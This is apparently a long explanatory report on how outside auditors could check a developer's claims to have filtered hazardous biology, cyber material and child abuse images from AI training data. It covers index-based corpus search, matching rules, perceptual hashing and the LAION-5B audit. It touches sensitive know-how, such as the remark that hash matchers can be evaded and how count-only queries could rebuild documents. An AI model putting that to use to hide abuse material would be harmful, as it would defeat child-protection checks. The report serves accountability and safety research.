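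AI-written training text can restate hazardous knowledge in a form unlike anything in the filter's examples, and it may enter the mix after the web data has been filtered. The midtraining data for *Deep Ignorance* included a small set of AI-written science questions and answers. Among the documents removed from this set, most of those the team inspected did contain biology related to the filter's targets. *Deep Ignorance* also tested adding AI-written documents with deliberately false biology to reduce the model's knowledge. These documents often raised the model's test scores instead, perhaps because they made it familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

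There is very little public evidence on filtering offensive cyber material. Anthropic's published experiment covered only CBRN, and O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of texts on offensive hacking as examples of what their classifier should let through, because their target was biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security. A developer that claims to have removed cyber material therefore has no well-documented public filter to cite as a precedent.

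Even a successful filter may reduce a model's performance unevenly. In the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues tested, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in one measure of performance on viral proteins. On another measure, some families showed almost no loss. A developer could therefore truthfully report a large average drop in performance even if the model had lost little on the viruses that most worry specialists.

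### Clean data without a safe model

The experiments on text suggest that removing documents can remove knowledge, but image generators seem harder to make safe this way. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. An automated classifier labeled images as unsafe if they fell into any of nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. Each model received 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them chosen to elicit unsafe images. When 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe, 26.4 percent of the outputs were unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs fell to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and to 16.6 percent when none were.

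To test whether unsafe images missed by the filter explained this result, the team rebuilt the clean collection with only the images that four different classifiers all labeled safe, which removed another 14.7 percent. The unsafe share of outputs fell only to 13.6 percent. Because the original collections consisted of AI-generated images, the team also tried real photographs from the web, filtered with the original classifier. The unsafe share then rose to 23.1 percent. The four classifiers might all miss the same unsafe images, but Friedrich and colleagues think it more likely that the model combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

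Part of the problem lay in a separate, previously trained component that the generator used to interpret prompts. Replacing it with one trained for safety cut the share of unsafe outputs from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. An auditor who inspected only the training images would have missed that component. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small collection that all four classifiers rated entirely safe then raised its share of unsafe outputs to 25.3 percent.

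The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 percent of outputs were unsafe when the training set held about 8 million images, and 26.2 percent were unsafe when it held 1 million. A developer that reports only how many hazardous items remain therefore leaves out an important figure, the share of the training data they make up.

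These percentages come from a deliberately adversarial test. With ordinary prompts, only about 1 percent of outputs were unsafe, regardless of the training data. The absolute rates also depended on the classifier, ranging from 9.2 to 19.3 percent for the cleanest model. Friedrich and colleagues stress that their definition of "unsafe" is not a legal one and that they neither trained nor tested on CSAM.

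Creţu and colleagues studied the CSAM problem more directly, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Some child-safety organisations recommend keeping all images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, because a generator may be able to combine the two even if it was never trained on CSAM. To test this filtering, the researchers trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data and asked for pictures of a child wearing glasses. The models trained on filtered data produced such pictures less often, and the children in them looked at least six years older. Still, at most 12 attempts were needed for a 95 percent chance of getting such a picture, and fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty. The researchers conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models that people can download and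 modify.

The researchers also simulated a perfect filter by testing an existing model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried made the model draw the character, but it could do so after fine-tuning on pictures of the character. So a perfect filter may stop a model from producing something completely unfamiliar, at least until someone trains the model further. Real children are a harder case because they resemble adults, who still appear in the training data.

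Filtering also had side effects. When researchers asked the filtered models for a "mother", the models drew noticeably older women, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from the German research centre CISPA.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that could explain why filtering works better for virology than for unsafe images. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge. They base this on other text experiments, in which filtering out toxic language did not reliably make models safer. The image results seem to fit, since a model can compose an unsafe scene from common parts. If the hypothesis is right, hacking would fall between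 the two categories, because it needs some precise facts but also a great deal of general programming skill.

### The dispute over whether filtering is worth it

People who have tried filtering disagree about its value. In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic wrote in an online discussion that the company had tried filtering hazardous data but that doing so "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". The researcher expected the problem to grow as AI systems increasingly look things up with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training.

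Another participant argued that even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, the model could still find that knowledge on the web. The developer would therefore have to train the model not to do so or monitor how people used the model. If those measures worked, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that such accounts from inside companies are useful but leave out too much. The account left unclear whether Anthropic had used a simple term list or several stages, what it had put in place of the removed documents, and whether it had tested the models on textbook questions or on realistic tasks designed by experts. The replacement documents mattered a lot in *Deep Ignorance*, where extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The researcher accepted that simple filters are hard to make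 precise, but pointed out that open models need them more, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's monitoring.

I think that last point settles part of the dispute. The argument from web search is fairly strong for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, if the monitoring works, but much weaker for an open model. Filtering could also be worthwhile for a closed model as a backup, since monitoring sometimes fails.

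The experimental record is also mixed. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, welcomes the agreement between *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's published experiment but finds it harder to reconcile them with negative results from OpenAI. Model size may partly explain the difference. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models. But the token-level paper also warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. Its experiments did not go beyond 7 billion parameters, so they cannot rule this out for today's largest models.

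Some researchers are looking for ways to keep hazardous knowledge available to people who need it. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested training a general model on filtered data, then making a second version with the removed material for registered users such as biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with the company AE Studio that also aims to limit access to trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe one technique that confines dual-use knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release. A developer using this technique would deliberately train on the hazardous text, so it could not claim to have removed that text from the training data, though it could perhaps claim that the released model lacked the knowledge.

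### The records an auditor needs

To check a filter, an auditor would need five kinds of record from whoever ran it:

- The written definition that was in force when the filter ran, with a note of how often specialists disagreed about borderline examples.
- The code for every stage, including any term lists, the trained classifier itself, and the software that extracts text from web pages and scans.
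- The threshold for each classifier and training stage, with the reasons for choosing it and the share of documents that nearby settings would have removed. A threshold means little without its classifier. Anthropic's was 0.939 and the main one in *Deep Ignorance* was 0.0105, yet this doesn't show that Anthropic's filter was more lenient.
- The labelled test set, kept apart from tuning, with precision and recall reported separately for each language and type of source. It should contain real documents from the corpus, including some that the first stage let through.
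- Removal logs that show, for each source, how many documents each stage flagged or cleared, and what replaced those removed. With a cryptographic hash of each removed document, an auditor could rerun the filter on a sample of the original data and see whether the results match the log.

The removed documents are harder to share because they may be the most concentrated collection of hazardous material the developer has. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered-out text as a precaution. An auditor would need to read at least a sample of the removed text, probably on the developer's premises, to judge whether the filter followed its definition of hazardous content.

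## Searching a training corpus for hazardous text

An auditor can use removal logs to see what a filter took out, but has to search the filtered corpus to find out what stayed in. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would be far too slow. Search engines avoid this by building an index in advance, a file that records where each piece of text appears. Outsiders have built such indexes for many public corpora, so the technique is well understood, but it is harder to use on a corpus that the auditor isn't allowed to see.

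### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine of that name that relies on a suffix array. A suffix is whatever remains of a text from a given position to the end. Their toy example, the string "aabaca", has six suffixes, which look like this in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
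| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. It doesn't store the suffixes themselves, because each number gives the position in the text where a suffix starts.

Suffixes that begin the same way are next to each other, like words in a dictionary. To count the letter "a", the engine finds the first and last suffixes that start with it, at ranks 1 and 4, so the letter occurs four times. It finds each of these by checking the middle of the list, keeping the half that contains the answer, and repeating. Each search takes about 42 halvings in a list of 5 trillion entries, and doubling the corpus adds only one more.

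Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of letters. Its index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the pointer. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine and used 10 terabytes (TB) of disk. Counting how often a phrase occurs then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for a phrase of 1,000 tokens. The team indexed four public corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. At 7 bytes per token, an index of the 32 trillion tokens behind one of DeepSeek's newest models would need roughly 220 TB, which would cost little compared with training the model.

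Storage matters more when searching the whole web. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) puts the cost of storing an Internet-size index with earlier methods at about $500,000 a month. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index to 44 percent of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is common in genetics. The FM-index stores only one in 32 of the pointers and computes the rest when needed, which makes searches slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a 1,000-character passage can take 25 seconds.

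Xu and colleagues needed the equivalent of 50 days on one machine to index 46 TB of text. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB, would take 1,200 machine-days. The team has since indexed a total of 83 TB, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, according to Liu's thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*. That appears to be the largest body of text that outsiders can search in this way.

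### Searching by word and by meaning

A suffix array suits an auditor who knows the exact phrase, but an inverted index is more convenient for finding documents that mention two terms anywhere. Like the index of a book, it lists the documents that contain each word and the positions where the word occurs.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) combined an inverted index with a program that scans every document and computes counts. They applied this toolkit to ten corpora totalling 35 TB and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates. They also searched for phone numbers using fixed digit patterns and checked 100 matches per corpus by hand. All the checked matches in one collection of scientific papers were real phone numbers, compared with only 7 percent in LAION-2B-en, which consists of image captions. An auditor therefore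 can't assume that a query's precision on one kind of text holds for another.

Both kinds of index miss text that uses different words from the query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) addresses part of this problem with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that are not in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", drops combinations that never occur in the corpus, and does the same for "medal". Without this pruning, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the length of the query.

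SoftMatcha 2 can find far more text than an exact search. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times, while "olympic gold medalist", without the first "s", occurs 95,816 times. An exact search for the first phrase would miss the second. However, SoftMatcha 2 works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

Embedding search can find a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the original. A language model converts each passage into a single vector, its embedding, and the search engine returns the passages whose vectors are closest to that of the query. Yoneda and colleagues note that this method scales to very large corpora but captures only coarse similarity of topic and ignores word order. This is a serious weakness for weapons biology, since a dangerous protocol and a safety lecture about it have the same topic. The search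 also returns the closest passages even when nothing in the corpus matches the query, so the auditor has to choose a cut-off or read the results.

Running the embedding model over a whole corpus would probably take more resources than storing the resulting vectors. If an auditor cut the 6 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix into 500-token passages and stored 1,000 two-byte numbers for each, the vectors would take up about 24 TB, which is unlikely to be an obstacle.

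| Tool | What it finds | Text indexed | Index size | Typical query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Exact phrases | 5 trillion tokens | 7 bytes per token | Under 0.02 seconds |
| Infini-gram mini | Exact phrases | 46 TB, later 83 TB | 44% of the text | Up to 0.4 seconds for short phrases |
| SoftMatcha 2 | Phrases with similar words | 1.4 trillion tokens (6.7 TB) | 21.6 TB | Under 0.3 seconds |

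A search can also start from something the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that traces an answer from one of the Allen Institute's open models back to its training data. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches that are long and made of uncommon words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each one.
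4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by relevance to the conversation.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training, so it covers sources that a check of the pretraining corpus alone would miss. A commercial developer could run the same tool on its own data. If a model that was supposedly never trained on a hazardous text reproduced a long passage of it, an auditor could use the tool to find the document that had not been removed. Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Finding no match is also weak evidence that the corpus is clean, since models mostly rephrase what they learn.

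### When two texts count as a match

People have most often used exact matching to look for benchmark contamination, which is when test questions appear in the training data. Auditors usually split each question into overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams, and search the data for them. Many use sequences of 13 words, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

A 20-word sentence contains eight such sequences: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on up to words 8 to 20. Suppose a web page quotes the sentence with one word changed:

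- If the first word differs, seven of the eight sequences still match, or 88 percent.
- If the second word differs, six match, or 75 percent.
- If the tenth word differs, none match, because all eight sequences contain it.

An auditor who accepts a single matching sequence would flag the first two versions. One who requires an 80 percent match would flag only the first. Both would miss the third, although any reader would say it is the same sentence.

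Published audits differ in what they count as a match. Liu, Min and colleagues discarded a training document if at least 80 percent of its 13-grams appeared in their test data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, counted a test question as present if a single 13-word sequence matched. Xu and colleagues searched for 50-character strings and called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of the strings matched, and "suspicious" if 20 to 80 percent did.

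Different searches can give very different results. For MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, Kim and colleagues found a match for 0.64 percent of the questions in a web corpus called DCLM, while Xu and colleagues rated 27.7 percent dirty. Much of the gap probably arises because Kim and colleagues searched a sample of at most a million documents, while Xu and colleagues searched about 17 TB. The matching rules also affect the result, since a 50-character match covers only about nine words, and a rule that requires a 13-word match misses any question with fewer than 13 words. A report that an auditor "found no overlap" therefore means little unless it includes the matching rule and the amount of text searched.

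The auditor also has to decide which differences to ignore when comparing texts, such as capital letters, punctuation and accents, a step called normalisation. Xu and colleagues used a case-sensitive search and acknowledge that they may have missed copies with small differences. Yoneda and colleagues checked how much a looser search would add. In seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and their method flagged 36 more. They read those 36 by hand and confirmed 29. Of these, 18 had nearly the same wording, sometimes differing only by a comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

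The looser search added about 9 percent to the count, which suggests that exact matching works fairly well for benchmarks. I expect it to do much worse on hazardous knowledge, because people copy test questions word for word, while a laboratory technique can appear in a hundred papers without any two sharing a sentence.

Program code causes a similar problem, because renaming parts of a program, such as its variables, doesn't change what it does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with altered names and found it much worse than a rival method at identifying the source of longer snippets. An exact-match search for known attack programs would probably have the same weakness.

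Even a genuine match does not establish that the corpus contains the harmful part of a text. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their matches. In DCLM, 83 percent of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in its original form, but 11 percent appeared with no answer, and 1 percent were coincidences. In one newer Common Crawl snapshot, 30 percent had no answer. Similarly, a search for a biology paper could match a page that gives its title and abstract but not its methods, so someone has to read at least some of the matching documents.

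Searching only part of a corpus can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues checked the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, against snapshots of Common Crawl. They rated 2.7 percent of the passages dirty in one snapshot from early 2025, and 33 percent in the next one they checked. An auditor who had searched only the first would have badly underestimated the share of dirty passages.

### What outsiders have found in open corpora

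Researchers have searched several public corpora for harmful text, mostly toxic language and misinformation. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built an inverted index of about 1.5 TB of text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. The text came from a filtered version of the web corpus FineWeb-2 that the Swiss AI project had prepared for its language model. The researchers then searched the index for every entry in a published dictionary of slurs and other abusive terms.

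Most types of query took less than 0.2 seconds on average, but fuzzy queries, which tolerate spelling differences, took 3.5 seconds in German. The German phrase searches returned about 7,600 documents per term, so much abusive language had survived the filtering. That figure may be too low, because the search software, Elasticsearch, stops counting at 10,000 matches by default. It also doesn't measure prevalence, because nobody read the documents to see how many were abusive and how many were, for instance, dictionary entries.

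Another of their searches, for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism" in an English corpus, shows why this matters. The top results included a page promoting the claim, news reports of court cases that rejected it, and a blog post arguing that it was false. A search for the name of a pathogen would produce the same kind of mixture.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. The model labelled a page "toxic" if it promoted or enabled harm and "topical" if it only discussed harm.

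| Corpus | Toxic, all categories (%) | Toxic, illegal activities (%) | Topical, all categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| C4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| FineWeb | 3.9 | 0.9 | 10.6 |

The filtering behind C4 and FineWeb clearly reduced sexual content but made almost no difference to pages promoting illegal activities. About a third of those pages concerned hacking, so hacking pages would make up roughly 0.3 percent of each corpus. At that rate, the 38.8 billion English documents that the Olmo 3 team had before deduplication would include more than 100 million hacking pages.

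These rates depend on how accurate the labels are. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o had a precision of 77 percent and a recall of 77 percent for illegal activities, but only 21 of those pages were toxic examples of that category. The researchers also deliberately filled the test set with harmful pages, so precision on the real web could well be lower. They studied only English and classed tutorials on ethical hacking as topical rather than toxic, which someone worried about offensive cyber material might dispute.

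The measured rate of hazardous text can depend more on the search method than on the corpus. Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for toxic language. A classifier flagged between 1 and 16.5 percent of the documents in each corpus, and a list of terms flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 percent. None of these studies was designed to measure weapons-related biology, so their rates can't be used as a baseline for checking a developer's claim to have removed it.

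### Checking an exclusion by label

Biological data can be much easier to check than prose, because databases of genetic sequences usually record which organism each sequence came from. The best-known example is Evo 2, an open model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA and released in 2025. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, other animals and plants) from the training data, and published the dataset, OpenGenome2.

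An outsider can therefore check the exclusion in two ways. The first is to trace sequences back to their database records, look up the organism, and list any virus known to infect eukaryotes. Biologists defined this category independently of the developer, unlike "hazardous biology". The second is to compare known viral genomes with the dataset, using standard software for finding similar sequences. This check matters because database labels can be wrong or missing, especially for DNA collected from soil or seawater. Some matches would be false positives, since animal genomes contain the remains of ancient viruses.

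Neither check would show that the model can't learn about the excluded viruses. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on genomes of viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, though it did only modestly better than chance. This agrees with what Maiwald and colleagues found for protein models. The Evo 2 exclusion is a rare case where outsiders can test a data removal claim quite thoroughly, but it gives limited protection once anyone can download the model.

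### Querying a corpus that stays closed

Evo 2's developers published their training corpus, but commercial developers are unlikely to do the same. A developer could still index its corpus on its own machines and answer an auditor's queries. The search would be routine, but the result would depend heavily on who wrote the queries and when the developer first saw them.

If the developer chose the queries, it could search for the terms its filter already used and truthfully report finding nothing. Independent specialists should therefore write the queries, working from the developer's definition of what it removed. The queries should include passages that the definition clearly covers, borderline cases, and paraphrases in several languages. They should also include harmless sentences that are almost certain to be in any web corpus. If a search for the harmless sentences found nothing, the index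 would be faulty or incomplete.

A developer that saw the queries early could delete the matching passages and leave everything similar in place. To prevent this, the developer could publish a commitment (a fingerprint of the corpus) before receiving the queries. The auditor could also publish a hash of the query list beforehand, so that nobody could accuse it of choosing queries after seeing the results. Once the developer has seen a query, the auditor should assume that the query is useless for testing the next model.

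The developer does not need to hand over any text at first. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public documentation for querying its indexes online, describes a query that returns only the number of times a phrase appears in a corpus. For "University of Washington" in RedPajama, the count is 2,349,754. Returning only counts protects most of the personal data, copyrighted text and trade secrets in a corpus, but someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct a document by extending a phrase one word at a time. The developer could reasonably limit the number of queries or report only broad ranges.

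The auditor also can't tell from counts alone whether a match is a protocol or a news story that quotes a line of it. Somebody has to read the text around a sample of the matches, probably in a secure room on the developer's premises. The auditor should also ask how many different documents a count represents, because a thousand matches may all come from one page that the developer repeated in the training mix.

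A list of search queries about weapons is as sensitive as a filter's term list, and the number of matches for each query would also show which details are easy to find online. The auditor therefore has reason to hide the list from the public and perhaps from most of the developer's staff.

The 13-word method could partly hide the auditor's queries from the developer. The auditor could supply hashes of 13-word sequences instead of the words, and the developer could compare them with hashes of its own corpus. The developer would learn which passages matched, since it holds the text, but would find it very hard to work out the queries that found nothing. Both sides would first have to agree on how to normalise the text. Hashes match only exact copies, so to find paraphrases, the auditor would have to trust someone on the developer's side with the actual queries.

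## Matching images and video against lists of known abuse material

Developers can also search images for CSAM by comparing the images' hashes with lists of known material kept by child-protection organisations. This lets them check billions of images without anyone viewing one, which matters because few people may lawfully view CSAM. Outsiders have used the same method to check a large public training dataset.

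### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, uses cryptographic hashes (MD5 and SHA-1) to find exact copies of a file and a perceptual hash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, to find altered ones, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024).

Two different files almost never share a cryptographic hash by accident, so a match is strong evidence that a file is a copy of one on the list. But AI developers often shrink images before training, which changes the hash. A developer that relies on exact matching should therefore hash each image as downloaded from the web, before shrinking it.

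A perceptual hash records roughly what an image looks like. A much simplified version divides the image into eight blocks, measures the brightness of each, and writes 1 for a block brighter than the average and 0 for a darker one. Saving the image again changes the brightness values slightly:

| Image | Brightness of the eight blocks | Average | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 40, 30, 190, 105, 60, 20 | 103.1 | 11001100 |
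| Saved again | 198, 183, 42, 28, 188, 101, 61, 22 | 102.9 | 11001000 |

The two hashes differ in one position, so the distance between them is 1. The software reports a match if the distance is at or below a threshold the user sets.

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released as open source, works on a similar principle. It summarises the broad patterns of light and dark in an image as a 16 by 16 grid of bits, 256 in all. Meta suggests counting two images as a match if 31 or fewer bits differ. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 bits on average, so false matches probably come mostly from images that look alike in outline, such as two pictures with the same plain layout.

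According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, applies a filter, divides the result into sections and takes measurements from each. To compare two images, the software computes the distance between their sets of measurements. Accepting a larger distance as a match finds more heavily altered copies but also flags more harmless images.

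PhotoDNA handles video by fingerprinting selected "key frames" in a similar way, and Meta and YouTube have their own video-matching tools. Matching video requires many more comparisons. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than a million hours of video, and sampling one frame per second from a million hours would produce 3.6 billion images. A training clip of a few seconds might also contain none of the frames used to make the listed fingerprints.

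### Who keeps the lists

The main lists come from NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, also maintains a database that companies can use. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends NCMEC's lists, one of which covers AI-generated material, and an IWF matching service for small businesses.

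Microsoft and NCMEC do not publish the full details of PhotoDNA or the contents of the database, because attackers could use them to avoid detection. *Do You See What I See?* points out that this secrecy also prevents independent audits.

Secrecy has not fully protected the tools either. Researchers have shown that someone can alter an image so that PhotoDNA or PDQ no longer recognises it, or create a different image that falsely matches. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* also raises the possibility that a PhotoDNA hash preserves so much of the original picture that possessing the hash would be illegal. Deliberately disguised images are probably less of a problem in data scraped from the web than in uploads to a platform that scans them, since most people who post an image are not thinking about AI training. But the organisations have a good reason to restrict who can hold their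 lists, because a hash might reveal too much of the original picture.

### Why a good matcher can be mostly wrong

Suppose a dataset has 5 billion images, 1,000 of which are on the list. The software finds all 1,000, but it also wrongly matches one harmless image in a million. It will report about 5,000 false matches along with the 1,000 true ones, so its precision is 1,000 out of 6,000, or about 17 percent.

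| False-match rate | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 95% |

An error rate of one image in a million is a demanding standard. If the list has 16 million entries, the software in effect compares every image with all 16 million, so to meet that standard it can be wrong about only one pair in 16 trillion.

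An auditor can improve precision without changing the software by searching where abuse images are more common. If 800 of the 1,000 are among 50 million images that are suspicious on other evidence, searching only those 50 million would produce about 50 false matches and raise precision to 94 percent. The auditor would miss the other 200. Missing them may be acceptable for someone trying to show that a dataset contains abuse images, but not for a developer trying to remove them all.

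### The audit of LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the fullest outside check of a training dataset for CSAM so far. David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION had compiled the list from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image generators.

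Thiel began in September 2023, after someone outside Stanford noticed suspicious entries and could not get anyone to act. Thiel sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched and fingerprinted the images, so the Stanford team did not have to download them for this step. By default the service accepted five queries a second, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken about 37 years.

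Thiel therefore combined several methods, as he explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He selected the links most likely to lead to abuse material, using captions and the safety scores that LAION had attached to each image, and sent them to PhotoDNA.
2. The Canadian Centre, whose staff may lawfully view such images, examined the matches and sorted out the false ones.
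3. He used the confirmed matches to look for similar images. This was possible because an embedding was available for every image in the dataset. The nearest neighbours gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which he also sent to PhotoDNA.
4. For images that PhotoDNA did not recognise, he ran a classifier from Thorn in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian Centre.
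5. He compared exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from NCMEC.

People confirmed matches before the third step, which made the search more accurate. If PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a picture of a toaster, to use Thiel's example, the search for neighbours would have returned more pictures of toasters. The classifier in the fourth step could also identify abusive images that were not on the lists because nobody had reported them.

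The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The other 2,218 may include true matches, because about 30 percent of the links that Thiel checked were already dead and the Canadian analysts could not always judge a person's age. Other published figures differ partly because they count different things. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* refers to "hundreds" of known images, which leaves out those that analysts confirmed for the first time.

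Thiel describes his report's result as "inherently a significant undercount", in a passage reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 3555*. He attributes the undercount to incomplete hash lists, dead links, inaccurate safety scores and the lack of access to the images as LAION had originally processed them. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

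LAION had filtered the dataset before release, using keywords and a model that matches images to text. Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known image while it was collecting the links. LAION's own safety classifier had rated most of the abuse images as very likely to be unsafe. But LAION published these ratings alongside the links and left developers to decide what to exclude. Thiel says the first models were trained on data that included the images rated very likely to be unsafe.

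The audit does not establish how many of these images any particular model was trained on. Some links stopped working between training and the audit, and Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset. To determine the number for a given model, an auditor would need a record of the images used to train it.

### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset the day before Stanford published the report. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. LAION had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with hashes from the IWF, the Canadian Centre and Thiel.

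LAION could do this without visiting any of the links because it had computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of the images in early 2023, to guard against tampering with the dataset. It could compare those hashes with the lists even where the images had since disappeared. Any developer could keep such hashes and, because the lists grow every year, use them to check old training data again later, even after deleting the images.

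The results depended heavily on which list LAION used:

| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel's audit | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to more than 2,236 because they overlap. The two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the hashes from Thiel's audit. Some of those may be suspected images that nobody confirmed, but the gap suggests that exact matching against two large lists would have missed much of the abuse material. A developer that had used only the IWF's list could have truthfully reported checking its data against 2.2 million hashes and finding 18 matches.

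LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" and argues that this figure refutes claims of many thousands of links. It is a fair upper bound for links that lead to material the two organisations already knew about, since many of the links are probably dead. But it leaves out altered copies and unreported images, so Thiel's higher estimate remains possible.

Thiel worried that publishing a cleaned dataset would give people a guide to abuse material, because anyone could compare it with the old version and see which links had been removed. LAION therefore removed about 65 million other links at the same time, selected using keywords and safety scores. The 2,236 links are only about one in 29,000 of those removed, so people who hold old copies can use the difference between the versions to clean them without learning which links led to abuse images.

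### Abuse images in a dataset for training filters

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a later case involving NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software to detect nudity. By matching images and reviewing them by hand, the Centre found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of these showed identified or known victims.

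That is about one image in a thousand, which is thousands of times the rate Thiel confirmed in LAION-5B. Some of NudeNet's images came from adult pornography websites, and a dataset built to contain nudity is presumably much more likely to include abuse material than a broad sample of the web.

The dataset had been available for download since 2019. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. A developer could therefore filter its training data with a classifier trained on abuse images. An auditor of a removal claim should ask what the filter removed and where its training images came from.

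### Amazon's reports to NCMEC

Little can be learned from a hash match if the company that finds it supplies no details, as Amazon's scan of its training data shows. Amazon sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports from the scan in the first half of 2025, according to Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford. All companies together had sent only 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024.

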